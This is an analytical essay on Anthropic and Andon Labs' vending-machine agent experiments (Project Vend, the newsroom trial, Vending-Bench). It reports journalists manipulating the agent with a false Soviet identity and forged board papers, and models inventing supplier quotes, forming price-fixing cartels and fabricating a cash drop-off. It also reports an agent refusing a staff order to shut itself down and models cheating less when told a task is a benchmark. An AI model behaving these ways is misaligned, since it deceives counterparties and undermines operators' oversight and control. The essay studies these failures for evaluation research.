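Claudius was not a Soviet vending machine, so accepting Long's story was an identity lapse. In the blazer episode in spring 2025, Claudius had, as far as anyone knows, come up with the false identity on its own, and it kept claiming to be a person while employees told it the truth. In the newsroom, Long supplied the false identity, and Claudius resisted for more than 100 messages before accepting it.

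An article on the technology site Futurism describes Claudius's supposed visit to the Simpsons' address, then cites the newsroom test as evidence that its trouble "wasn't a one-off failure". The test does show that the shop could fail again, but not that Claudius was again likely to lose track of what it was on its own, because Long worked for hours to make that happen.

The newsroom episode is easier to explain than the blazer episode. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message strongly influences how far a model is from its usual character, and Long controlled the latest message throughout her conversation. For the blazer episode, nobody has identified a message on 31 March that had this effect.

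It is also unclear how fully Claudius adopted the role. The part of its announcement that Wilkins quotes promises "pure supply and demand without price signals" and doesn't mention the Soviet Union. "Ultra-Capitalist" is also an odd name for a giveaway run by a communist machine. Claudius may have been playing along with a joke, or it may have accepted Long's conclusion that the snacks should be free but dropped the story behind it. The distinction made no difference to the shop's finances, but it affects whether the episode counts as an identity lapse.

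### Cash beside the machine

Claudius also told a member of the newsroom that it had left cash for her beside the machine. She looked and found none. The published accounts don't mention a question or prank that prompted the claim, so it may be a closer parallel to the blazer episode than the Soviet story is.

Claudius said it had left cash for a customer, and it had also promised to make deliveries "in person" while wearing a blazer. Software can do neither, and both claims sent customers to a machine for something that was not there. The promise to deliver in person implied that Claudius had a body, but the cash claim did not necessarily imply this. A manager working from home might say "I left you some cash" after asking a colleague to do it, and Claudius relied on people for all its physical work. The cash claim was certainly a fabrication, but it could have been a false report of an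 errand rather than an identity lapse.

The newspaper's story doesn't date the claim about the cash but mentions it alongside version one's losses, so version one is the likelier source. If Claudius made the claim in the first week, it is another invention by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already made up a Venmo account. If the claim came later, it would be evidence that Sonnet 4.5 also invented physical acts in a real shop, even with a supervisor. Without a date, the claim can't support an argument that the newer model had stopped doing this.

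### Forged papers

Version two restored order for a while. Claudius again turned down requests for lower prices and special purchases. Seymour announced that it had stopped the free promotion and would wait for sales.

Long then returned with two sets of documents:

1. A PDF "proved" that the business was a public-benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Its mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees.
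2. Papers from a supposed board of directors suspended Seymour's power to make decisions. They also ordered a "temporary suspension of all for-profit vending activities".

Claudius accepted the documents. Seymour put up some resistance but eventually accepted them too, and everything was free again.

Even if the first document had been real, it should not have been enough. A US public-benefit corporation is still a for-profit company, so a mission to spread joy would not have stopped it from charging for crisps. The board papers were better designed, because a board can overrule a chief executive. If they had been real, Seymour would have been right to obey them.

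Blockworks also mentions that Claudius agreed to replace its AI CEO with a journalist. This presumably happened in version two, since version one had no CEO. It resembles the vote in Anthropic's office that briefly made an employee CEO, which took place before Sonnet 4.5 existed. If the newsroom incident did happen in version two, Sonnet 4.5 could make much the same mistake as an earlier model.

Seymour had been of little use as a check on Claudius in Anthropic's office, and it failed here too, though the situation should have suited it better. Long's papers attacked Seymour's own position, so it had an obvious reason to ask where they came from. Andon Labs ran the machine and could have told either agent within minutes that there was no such board, but the accounts don't mention either agent asking.

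### Deceived about authority, or confused about itself

The forged papers misled Claudius and Seymour about who controlled the business, but they did not cause an identity lapse, since neither agent misstated its own identity. There was no clear coherence lapse either, because giving the stock away was a reasonable way to comply once they believed that a board had ordered them to stop making a profit.

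A person could make the same mistake. Criminals regularly pose as bosses to get office workers to send money, and falling for this doesn't mean the workers are confused about their own identity. Companies protect themselves with procedures, such as having staff confirm unusual orders by phone. Claudius could have used a similar rule, with a fixed list of people who could change its instructions and a separate way to reach them. This would have done little about the blazer incident, because no one had instructed Claudius to be human.

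Version one was also deceived about authority when it believed in a newspaper rule against charging. Both versions failed in this way, but only version one is known to have accepted a false identity. That isn't good evidence that version two would have rejected one, because no account describes anyone telling it that it was a Soviet machine. Long had no need to try once her papers had worked.

Andon Labs' later agent, Vendo, did better when Fortune's journalists tested it, rejecting a forged letter that one of them had used Claude to write. But Lichtenberg reports that Vendo also refused when a member of staff asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. Petersson wondered aloud about a "self-preservation instinct". A simpler explanation is that Vendo treated the request as another customer's attempt to break it. An agent that refuses false orders still has to obey genuine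 ones, especially orders to shut down.

### Had the context window filled up?

According to Blockworks, Anthropic suggested that Claudius might have lost coherence because its context window filled up. The program might have dropped Claudius's earlier refusals from the context, or the standing instructions might have lost influence as the rest of the text grew. Either could explain why Claudius ruled out buying a PlayStation and then bought one.

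The exchange with Long alone probably would not have filled the context window. If her messages and the replies averaged 100 words, 140 of them would total 14,000 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 English words. The other journalists' messages and web search results could have filled much of the remaining space, and Andon Labs may have set the limit below 200,000 tokens.

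Petersson told Latent Space that agents also broke down in the first Vending-Bench, although its sliding window kept the amount of text constant. One of the interviewers suggested repetition as a cause, because a model that sees the same problem 30 times may react more and more strongly. Repetition could also have played a role in the newsroom. After 100 messages about communism, much of the model's recent context would have been about communism, regardless of how much room was left in its context window.

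Anthropic's explanation accounts less well for the forged papers. An agent that had plenty of free space in its context window and remembered its instructions perfectly could still believe that a board had changed them. Seymour's initial resistance suggests that it had not forgotten its authority when the papers arrived. Logs of how full the window was when each version refused or gave in to a request would help settle the question, but no one has published them.

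Anthropic also said that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the public version of Claude. It had added no new classifiers, which are programs that screen messages for attempts to get around a model's safety training, for phase two. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how the public product would behave. But classifiers like these usually screen for dangerous requests, and it isn't obvious that they would have stopped Claudius from giving away crisps. Having fewer guardrails than the public product also doesn't explain any difference between the two versions in the trial, unless one had fewer than the other.

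### How much the comparison can show

The newsroom trial is the closest thing to a side-by-side test of the two setups in a real shop, because both served the same office within three weeks. This removes some of the differences between phase one and phase two at Anthropic.

| | Version one | Version two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Supervisor | None | Seymour Cash |
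| Time in charge | About a week | About two weeks |
| Customers | A handful, then nearly 70 journalists | Journalists who already knew the machine |
| At first | Refused unsuitable purchases | Refused discounts and special purchases |
| What led to free goods | A Soviet identity and an invented office rule | Forged company and board papers |
| Known identity lapse | Yes, induced by a user | None reported |
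| Outcome | Everything free | Everything free |

However, the model and the supervisor changed at the same time, so the trial can't separate their effects. If version two was firmer at first, Sonnet 4.5 might have been harder to persuade, or Seymour might have held Claudius back. If it was no firmer overall, a better model might have made up for a useless supervisor.

The journalists had also changed their approach. By the second round, Long knew that patience worked on Claudius, and she moved from an absurd story to documents that imitated a company's real chain of command. Version two had to withstand a better attack for about twice as long, and probably without version one's quiet start. It may therefore have been a real improvement even though it failed. Comparing how many messages each version withstood would have been useful, but only version one's number is public.

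Each version ran only once. Even if the old setup failed in every such trial and the new one in only half of them, one run of each would end in two failures half the time, so the identical outcomes are weak evidence of how large the difference was. They do show that the newer setup, even with its supervisor, could still lose control of its prices to a determined customer.

Wilkins reports that Logan Graham of Anthropic called the result "enormous progress" and expected that Claudius or a similar model would one day make its owner a lot of money. Anthropic's office shop gives this view some support, but the newsroom test gives it very little, since both versions were firm at first and ended up charging nothing.

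A better test would run the old and new models with and without a supervisor, and try each combination on several groups of customers who had not practised on another version. Andon Labs instead turned to simulations with newer models. According to Blockworks, it saw no need to repeat the real-world tests because running vending machines had become "too easy" for the newer models. But the hard part in the newsroom was dealing with nearly 70 people who wanted the business to fail.

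## What changes when only the model is replaced in a simulated shop?

In the newsroom, the model and the supervisor changed at the same time. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, every model gets the same task, tools and instructions, so a difference between two models' results within one version of the simulation must come from the models or from chance.

In the first version, released in early 2025, every model failed in some runs, often because it misread a delivery date. By 2026 the best Claude models could run the business for a simulated year without an obvious decline, but several of them lied to suppliers and fixed prices with competitors.

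### The simulated business

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave each model $500 and a machine with 12 slots, which cost $2 a day to operate. To make money, the agent had to repeat a short cycle:

1. It searched for products and emailed a wholesaler to order them. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the wholesaler's replies, using real information about the company.
2. It waited a few days for the goods to reach its storage.
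3. It told a sub-agent, which stood in for a human worker, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash.
4. It moved on to the next day, when the program reported sales and new emails.

The customers never spoke, and a formula calculated how much of each product they bought. It started from a typical level of sales and adjusted for price, weather, season, day of the week and the variety of goods. For a product with a price elasticity of −2, for example, charging 10% above the reference price would cut expected sales by about 20%.

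A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for 10 days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, which included its cash, any money still in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each model had five runs, and most runs took five to 10 hours.

### How Claude did in 2025

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Average days until sales stopped |
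|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67, when the run ended |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |

Sonnet had the highest average net worth of any model and beat the human player, who had one five-hour attempt. But only three of its five runs increased its net worth, and at least one sold nothing. Five runs are too few to estimate precisely how often a model fails. If two out of five go badly, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%, at 95% confidence.

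Sonnet and Haiku had identical tools and used them in a similar pattern, but Haiku's tool use rarely led to sales. Sonnet sold about 68 times as many units on average. This is cleaner evidence that the model matters than anything from the office shop. However, the paper predates Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it doesn't compare the models that ran Claudius.

In its best run, Sonnet tracked average daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the human player had not noticed. It also wrote a long summary in its notes every day but never looked these summaries up, just as Luna never looked up its attendance policy.

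### From a late delivery to the FBI

Most breakdowns began with the same small mistake. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. They sometimes came later in the day, so the sub-agent reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again later.

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and went as follows:

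1. After failing to restock, Sonnet wrongly concluded that 10 days without sales would end the business. The actual rule concerned unpaid fees.
2. It looked for a support team that did not exist and sent an urgent email to an "Executive Team".
3. It declared the business closed.
4. When the $2 daily fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing cyber financial crime".
5. The program reminded it to continue its mission. Sonnet replied that the business was dead and "only crimes are occurring", and later cited the laws of physics as proof that the business no longer existed.

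In one run, Sonnet calculated that $24 had been stolen and $476 was still under attack. Its lowest score was also $476, probably from the same run. That is more than GPT-4o's average of $335, although GPT-4o sold something in every run. An agent that breaks down but loses little money can therefore outscore one that runs a bad but functioning business. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer vending test, argues more generally that little can be learned from final results about why agents succeed or fail.

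Haiku checked its storage once, before an order had arrived, and decided that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day. At first it gave 30 days' notice of legal action, but eventually it gave only one second. Haiku had paid $272.50 for the goods, and by the end it was claiming damages of $54,520.50, about 200 times as much. It also planned a "total nuclear legal intervention", a phrase much like the supervisor's language in the later payment crisis.

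In Andon Labs' real shops, a reminder to make a profit often got an agent back on track. In the simulation, Sonnet refused for hundreds of messages, despite repeated standard reminders to keep using its tools. These reminders may have been less useful because they contained no information about the delivery or the state of the business.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, did recover. It announced that its business had failed, begged for something to do and started writing a story about itself, in which the agent reread a delivery email and noticed the date. Gemini then had the machine restocked and made some sales. Claudius also recovered from the blazer episode through a story, but Gemini's story led it to something true about its situation.

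### Did a full context window cause the breakdowns?

After the newsroom trial, Anthropic suggested that Claudius might have lost coherence because its context window had filled. Backlund and Petersson had already tested a similar idea in the simulation. Their program gave each model only the latest 30,000 tokens, or about 22,000 English words. For nine models, they compared the average day this window filled with the average day sales stopped.

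Sonnet's context window filled after 51 days, but it kept selling until day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its window filled on day 32. Across the nine models, the day the window filled and the day sales stopped were only weakly correlated (0.167). Backlund and Petersson concluded that longer input could not be the only cause of the decline. They also tried GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and found that it did worse with larger ones.

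The correlation is weak evidence because it rests on only nine data points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. It also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its context window filled. Excluding that model raises the correlation to about 0.81.

Even a correlation that high would not show that full context windows cause breakdowns. The paper measures both dates in simulated days, and an agent that writes more messages per day will fill its window in fewer days, and its run may also end sooner.

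The test also checks one version of Anthropic's explanation better than the other. If models struggle because their input gets longer, they should get worse while the window is filling, and Sonnet did not. Claudius might instead have failed because its earlier refusals dropped out of the window, which could happen weeks after the window filled.

The individual breakdowns still suggest that a model can fail without a full context window. Haiku usually failed before it could have lost any text, and its typical mistake was misreading a recent email rather than forgetting an old one. This makes Anthropic's explanation less convincing as a general account, though it could still apply to the newsroom, where a different model faced dozens of people trying to change its mind.

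### Later Claude models in version 2

In November 2025, Andon Labs released *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of the simulation based partly on its experience with real machines. It adds late deliveries, customers who demand refunds and suppliers that try to cheat the agent. Each run lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. The agent again starts with $500, but the score is now only the money in its bank account at the end, so unsold stock does not count. Because of these changes, scores from the two versions are not comparable.

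The scores in the table come from Andon Labs' leaderboard on 23 September 2026, except those for the last two models, which come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published a day later. The agent had no competitors in any of these runs.

| Model, in order of release | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 ± $1,367 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
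| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Newer models did not always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.7 is much smaller than either model's margin of error. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also calls Opus 4.8 a step back in performance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the table with $15,515.

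All these models still earn far less than they could. *Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the test by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000. Opus 5 earned about 18% of that, though the estimate doesn't come from a person playing for a year.

The best models no longer seem to break down. In the first version, all the models used their tools much less after about 120 days. Andon Labs reports that the top performers in version 2 keep using them at a steady rate all year, with "no signs of performance degradation". Its 2026 criticism of Claude models focused on dishonesty and price-fixing.

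Weaker models can still lose nearly all their money. xAI's Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35. Rare breakdowns could also go unseen in the better models. A model that completes five runs without one could still have a true breakdown rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement since early 2025 comes from the models. Version 2 also has better tools for notes and reminders, and clearer instructions about the score. Comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in version 1 with Opus 5 in version 2 would mix the effects of the model with those of the tools and instructions. Comparisons between models within a version are fair, but neither the original paper nor the current top 10 includes the three models that ran Claudius through 2025.

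### Cartels and invented prices

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents have machines at the same location. They compete for customers and each is scored on its own money, but they can email and trade with each other. This lets them form a cartel, an agreement between competitors to keep prices high.

Andon Labs found the following behaviour across its solo and Arena runs. The details for Opus 4.6 come from a summary of Andon Labs' findings by the website Claude World. Some of the details for Opus 5 come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

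| Model | Price-fixing | False claims to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Recruited all three competitors into a cartel | Claimed to buy from one supplier only, and invented rival quotes |
| Opus 4.8 | Still joined cartels, but less than earlier models | None found |
| Fable 5 | The only model in its Arena test to propose a cartel | Invented a lower quote from a rival |
| Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games | Invented rival quotes |
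| Opus 5.5 | Considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time | Invented rival quotes and past prices |

Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively" from them, though it had also bought from competitors. In the Arena, it sent other agents to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sold chocolate at a large markup to agents that badly needed stock.

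Opus 4.8 was more honest, but Fable 5 went back to some of the old tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices. Fable 5 also formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two by a GPT model and one by Kimi, a Chinese model. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

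Opus 5.5 would not join cartels, but it continued to lie to suppliers. In one run, it had paid $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and claimed that an earlier distributor had charged the resulting prices for months.

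### Why lying is a different failure

Haiku and Opus 5.5 both sent suppliers false information. Haiku demanded a refund for goods that had arrived because it had lost track of the delivery. Opus 5.5 had the real prices and calculated false ones from them. Checking the inventory again might have stopped Haiku, but showing Opus 5.5 the correct prices again would not have made it more honest.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. Many of the fabrications in Andon Labs' real shops would be hard to classify this way, because nobody has published what was in the agent's context when it made them.

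This sort of misconduct may even require coherence. To run a cartel, an agent has to remember what the members agreed, watch their prices and respond if one of them cheats. Opus 4.6 also had to pursue its own interests for months while hiding what it had done. An agent that thinks its business no longer exists could hardly do this.

However, an agent can break an agreement because it has forgotten it, so the count of 11 doesn't measure how often Opus 5 did so deliberately.

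Coherence doesn't have to lead to dishonesty either. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were both supposed to maximise their balance, but only Opus 5 joined cartels, so the goal alone doesn't explain the difference. Telling the agent that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance may still encourage misconduct, and a critic could argue that a model in a business game is entitled to bluff.

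Breakdowns usually cost the operator money, but an invented quote can increase profit. A rising score could therefore mean that a model has become more coherent, more willing to lie, or both.

### What the simulation leaves out

Customers in version 2 can demand refunds by email, and suppliers try to cheat. But no simulated customer spends 140 messages persuading the agent that it is a Soviet vending machine, and there is no shared Slack channel where dozens of people can see which tricks work and repeat them. High scores are therefore weak evidence of whether Opus 5 would have kept charging for snacks in the newsroom.

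Models may also behave differently because they suspect that the business is not real. Even in the first version, o3-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote that it would "advance the simulation" to the next day. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, says in Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that current models' understanding of their situation includes training and testing.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how much this can matter. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt also mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the share fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author describes the work as very tentative, and it did not involve a shop. A model that suspects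 a test could also lie more than usual in Vending-Bench, if it thinks that no real supplier will lose money.

Vending-Bench doesn't measure identity lapses. Its score would not change if an agent claimed to be human but kept the machine well stocked. The instructions also make such claims harder to recognise, since version 2 calls the agent "Charles Paxton, an autonomous AI agent" and gives it a home office. If it signs an email with that name, it is following instructions. Claiming to have driven to the warehouse would be an identity lapse, but someone would have to search the messages to find it.

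Shevlin thinks models have improved in this respect. He told Sky News that they used to be in a "slightly dreamy, confused state" and often did not realise they were AI, but now have a good grasp of what they are. This fits the fact that no other blazer episode has been reported. But it is an expert's impression, and Andon Labs has not published a count of such claims from either version of the simulation.

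## Does the model or the tooling deserve the credit?

Anthropic and Andon Labs changed Claudius's model and its tooling over the same months, so Project Vend's results can't separate their effects. The evidence is better for some individual mistakes, such as selling below cost, which new tools and procedures probably did most to stop. Nobody can tell what, if anything, stopped Claudius from claiming to be human.

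### Two cells out of four

To separate two causes, researchers need results from all four combinations of old and new. Project Vend clearly filled only two.

| | Phase-one tooling | Phase-two tooling |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | Spring 2025: lost money, one identity lapse | Blurred: perhaps a few weeks in early summer 2025, with no separate results |
| **Claude Sonnet 4 or 4.5** | Empty | Late 2025: usually profitable, no reported identity lapse |

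Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have worked with better tools for a while. By 27 June 2025, Andon Labs had given Claudius more advanced tools, and Anthropic said the tools had made it more reliable. If Claudius was still running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this is the closest Project Vend came to testing the tooling alone. But Sonnet 4 had come out in May, and Anthropic doesn't say how it measured reliability or which model Claudius was using.

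Nobody has described a newer model running the shop with phase-one tools. The newsroom trial doesn't separate the two effects, because it also changed the model and the tools together.

### What two results leave open

Suppose the shop lost $50 a week with the old model and tools, and made $150 a week with the new ones. The table gives four possible explanations for this $200 gain. All the figures are invented.

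| Explanation | Old model, old tools | New model, old tools | Old model, new tools | New model, new tools | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the model | −$50 | $100 | $0 | $150 | $0 |
| Mostly the tools | −$50 | $0 | $100 | $150 | $0 |
| Both needed | −$50 | −$40 | −$30 | $150 | $170 |
| Either is enough | −$50 | $130 | $140 | $150 | −$170 |

Anthropic has results only for the columns where both are old or both are new, and these are the same in every row.

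The interaction is the total gain minus the gains from changing only the model and only the tools. If P is weekly profit, the interaction equals P(new model, new tools) − P(new model, old tools) − P(old model, new tools) + P(old model, old tools). When the interaction is large, there is no single way to divide the credit. In the "both needed" row, the new model adds $10 if it is introduced before the new tools and $180 if it is introduced after them.

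Interactions like this also occur in other agents. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested each of five models with three kinds of tooling on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. Changing the tooling alone moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, the strongest Claude model in the study gained the most from structured tooling, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their tooling.

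In the office shop, by contrast, a better model replaced some of the tooling. Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius now quotes fewer prices that are too low, so it needs a strict supervisor less.

Researchers also disagree about whether the model or the tooling usually matters more. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that tooling, which they call the harness, often matters more than the model in long tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software engineering test with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code, while six leading models using the standard harness scored within 4.9 points of each other.

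*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found the opposite when it ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether an agent solved a task, and the harness explained 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues had said that a larger effect from the model would count against their view.

Their argument also applies only to models of similar ability, which may not describe Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, scores on one coding test rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5 in the same simple harness. Changing only the harness raised the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 33.6% to 53.6%. Either a better model or a better harness could therefore have made a large difference to Claudius, although running a shop is very different from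 writing code.

### Sales below cost

The case for crediting the tooling is strongest here, because the visible purchase costs and the required check of price and delivery time directly address the mistake.

Anthropic counts the required checks among its most effective changes and compares procedures to an "institutional memory" that helps employees avoid common mistakes. Procedures suit a language model particularly well because Claudius may no longer have had last week's losses in its context window, but every call included the standing instruction to check prices.

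Anthropic writes that it was "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but it did so by prompting, and it doesn't describe any software that blocked a quote until Claudius had done the research. The check therefore worked only if the model followed the prompt, and Andon Labs had found that its agents gave discounts even when their instructions forbade it. A model that follows instructions more reliably would benefit more from the same procedure, so the gain would depend on both the model and the procedure.

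Showing Claudius the purchase costs relied less on it following instructions, since it only had to use a number it could already see. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could probably have done this too, in which case some of the metal-cube losses would have stopped without a new model.

### All-night messages

The overnight exchanges between Claudius and Seymour Cash came from the tooling, because phase one had no second agent and no channel for agents to talk to each other. Anthropic ended the exchanges with firmer prompts, though the change to Sonnet 4.5 may have helped.

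Petersson suspects that after a few hours the agents' own messages filled their context and crowded out outside information. If he is right, limiting the number of overnight messages should have worked with either model.

### Claims to be human

None of the new tools Anthropic lists was meant to stop Claudius from claiming to be a person. Several other changes could have done so:

- **A better model.** Shevlin, the Cambridge ethicist, thinks that newer models have a much better grasp of what they are.
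- **New instructions.** Anthropic rewrote them based on phase one but hasn't published the new text. It may have removed the "home office" or told Claudius never to claim a body.
- **Better records.** A database of real contacts would have given Claudius a way to find out that Sarah did not exist. This might have stopped the episode at its first false claim.
- **Separate conversations.** Each branch of Claudius handled one conversation, so it had fewer unrelated messages to confuse.

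Chance could also explain the lack of later lapses, since one episode is too few to show that the rate fell. After that episode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself finished phase one, and later a week in the newsroom, with no clear unprompted repeat.

### How far the simulation and the calendar favour the model

The simulated shops are the best evidence that the model deserves credit, because Andon Labs gives every model in Vending-Bench 2 the same tools. Andon Labs fitted a line through the record-setting models and found that the best score rose by $822 a month. Better tools can't explain that rise, though the line makes progress look steadier than it was because records can only go up.

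Andon Labs kept the tools simple to avoid favouring any one model. Backlund concedes that a model "may be lucky" and happen to suit those tools. Models might rank differently with other tools. The office shop's phase-two tools were more elaborate than the simulation's, so the gain in simulation may not match the gain in the office.

The timing of the profits fits Sonnet 4.5 better than Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 was available from May 2025, but the chart in The Decoder shows steady weekly profits only from October, just after Sonnet 4.5 came out. This isn't strong evidence for the newer model, because Anthropic kept changing the setup throughout, and a tool added in September could have produced the same pattern.

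### What August 2025 says about the tooling

After phase one, Anthropic wrote that many of Claudius's mistakes "very likely" came from too little scaffolding. It recommended a customer database, better search tools, stronger prompts and structured reflection on the business. Phase two included at least the first three, and sales improved. Anthropic made this prediction before phase two, so it counts for more than an explanation made afterwards. But Anthropic also predicted that more intelligent models would help, and the improvement fits both predictions.

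In August 2025, Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, including those running Claude Sonnet 4, so a newer model alone was not enough. Additional tooling had not been enough either, since at least one of these deployments had a supervisor and all the agents had notes and a daily prompt to reflect on their goals. Andon Labs doesn't specify which agents had the required price check or visible costs by then. If they had neither, the report is weak evidence against the tools that Anthropic later found most useful.

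Andon Labs has also changed the instructions while keeping the model fixed. Petersson told Latent Space that when the company told simulated shopkeepers it would score them only on ethics, not on money, they stopped lying and forming cartels. With less extreme wording, they still sometimes did so. Instructions alone can therefore greatly change an agent's conduct. However, the experiment concerned deliberate misconduct rather than confusion, and Petersson gave no figures.

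Treating tooling as a single cause is also misleading. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested combinations of common agent components in more than 32,000 trials and attributed 70% of their value to tool use. Adding memory made agents perform worse, and agents with every component did not perform best. The effects of the Project Vend changes may have been just as uneven. Price checks seem to have helped, while Seymour may have cost the shop money, so the overall effect of the new tooling could be a large gain partly offset by a smaller loss.

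### Bored customers, helpful staff and new products

Some of the improvement may have come from a change in the customers rather than in Claudius. Anthropic acknowledges that it helped when employees got tired of pressing Claudius for deals. An agent that is just as easy to persuade as before will give fewer discounts if customers ask for fewer.

The newsroom results support this explanation, because the customers there were new to the game and got the newer setup to give everything away within about two weeks. But they also tried much harder than ordinary customers would, so the New York and London offices would be a fairer comparison. Most employees there had not spent months haggling with Claudius. If those shops made money from the start, boredom could not explain much of the improvement, but Anthropic publishes only combined profits for all its sites.

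People also stopped some of the agents' bad deals. Suppose Claudius agrees to ten bad deals a week in both phases, each of which would lose $30. If staff stop two of them a week in phase one and eight in phase two, the weekly loss falls from $240 to $60, even though Claudius is no better at its job. That $180 difference is nearly as large as the whole gain in the invented example above.

Human approval of purchases prevented some losses. It stopped the $5 MacBook deal because Andon Labs still required a person to complete the purchase. But people also bought the stock in phase one, including the metal cubes Claudius ordered, so approval can explain the improvement only if reviewers became stricter. Anthropic hasn't published how many purchases they refused.

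The shop changed too. Andon Labs had expected Claudius to compare snack sales and adjust its stock, but employees mostly wanted to special-order unusual items. Backlund told Latent Space that the company later redesigned the machine around these orders, with drawers and more space. Custom goods can earn a better margin than soft drinks. The laser etching machine made some tungsten cubes profitable, but an older model could presumably have benefited from it too.

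One of the podcast's hosts also recalled that when he saw the shop in June, about two months after it started, it had a security camera to make sure people paid. Nobody has published theft figures, so the camera may have made no difference. But if it led more customers to pay, it would have raised the shop's profits even if Claudius's decisions were no better.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

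A simulated shop could fill all four cells while keeping the customers, products and human help the same. Other researchers have run smaller tests of this kind. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) varied the model and the tooling independently on a fixed set of scientific tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) crossed three models with four kinds of tooling on 15 retail tasks, with the same language model playing the customer throughout. Each combination ran each task only once, which is far too few runs to measure how often something as rare as the blazer episode happens.

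A test for Claudius could work as follows:

1. **Build four shopkeepers.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5 would each run with the phase-one tools and with the tools of late 2025. Seymour would be absent from all four, so that the results show how the tools affect a single agent.
2. **Repeat the same month.** Every run would start with the same cash and stock and last one simulated month. That is long enough to include the nineteenth day, when the blazer episode began.
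3. **Script the customers.** They would send the same opening messages on the same days, including ordinary orders, pleas for discounts and false claims about who is in charge. Another language model, also the same in every run, could write the follow-up messages.
4. **Plant a false note in half the runs.** On day 10, for example, the notes could list Sarah at Andon Labs as the contact for restocking. If identity lapses were more common in these runs, false notes would be a much more plausible cause of the original episode.
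5. **Define an identity lapse in advance.** It could be any unprompted claim to be human, to have a body or to have gone somewhere in person. Using an assigned name would not count, nor would role-play that a customer had requested. Messages from the same episode would count once, and the people counting would not know which shopkeeper had written them.
6. **Rescue nobody.** Staff would record when they would normally have stepped in, but let the deal go ahead.

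The number of runs needed depends on how often lapses occur and how large an improvement researchers want to detect. The table gives the runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two cells, at the usual 5% significance threshold. It assumes that the old setup averages one identity lapse a month, and that lapses are independent and occur at a constant rate.

| Rate in the improved cell | Runs needed in each cell |
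|---|---|
| No lapses at all | 8 |
| One every 10 months | 11 |
| One every 4 months | 19 |
| One every 2 months | About 50 |

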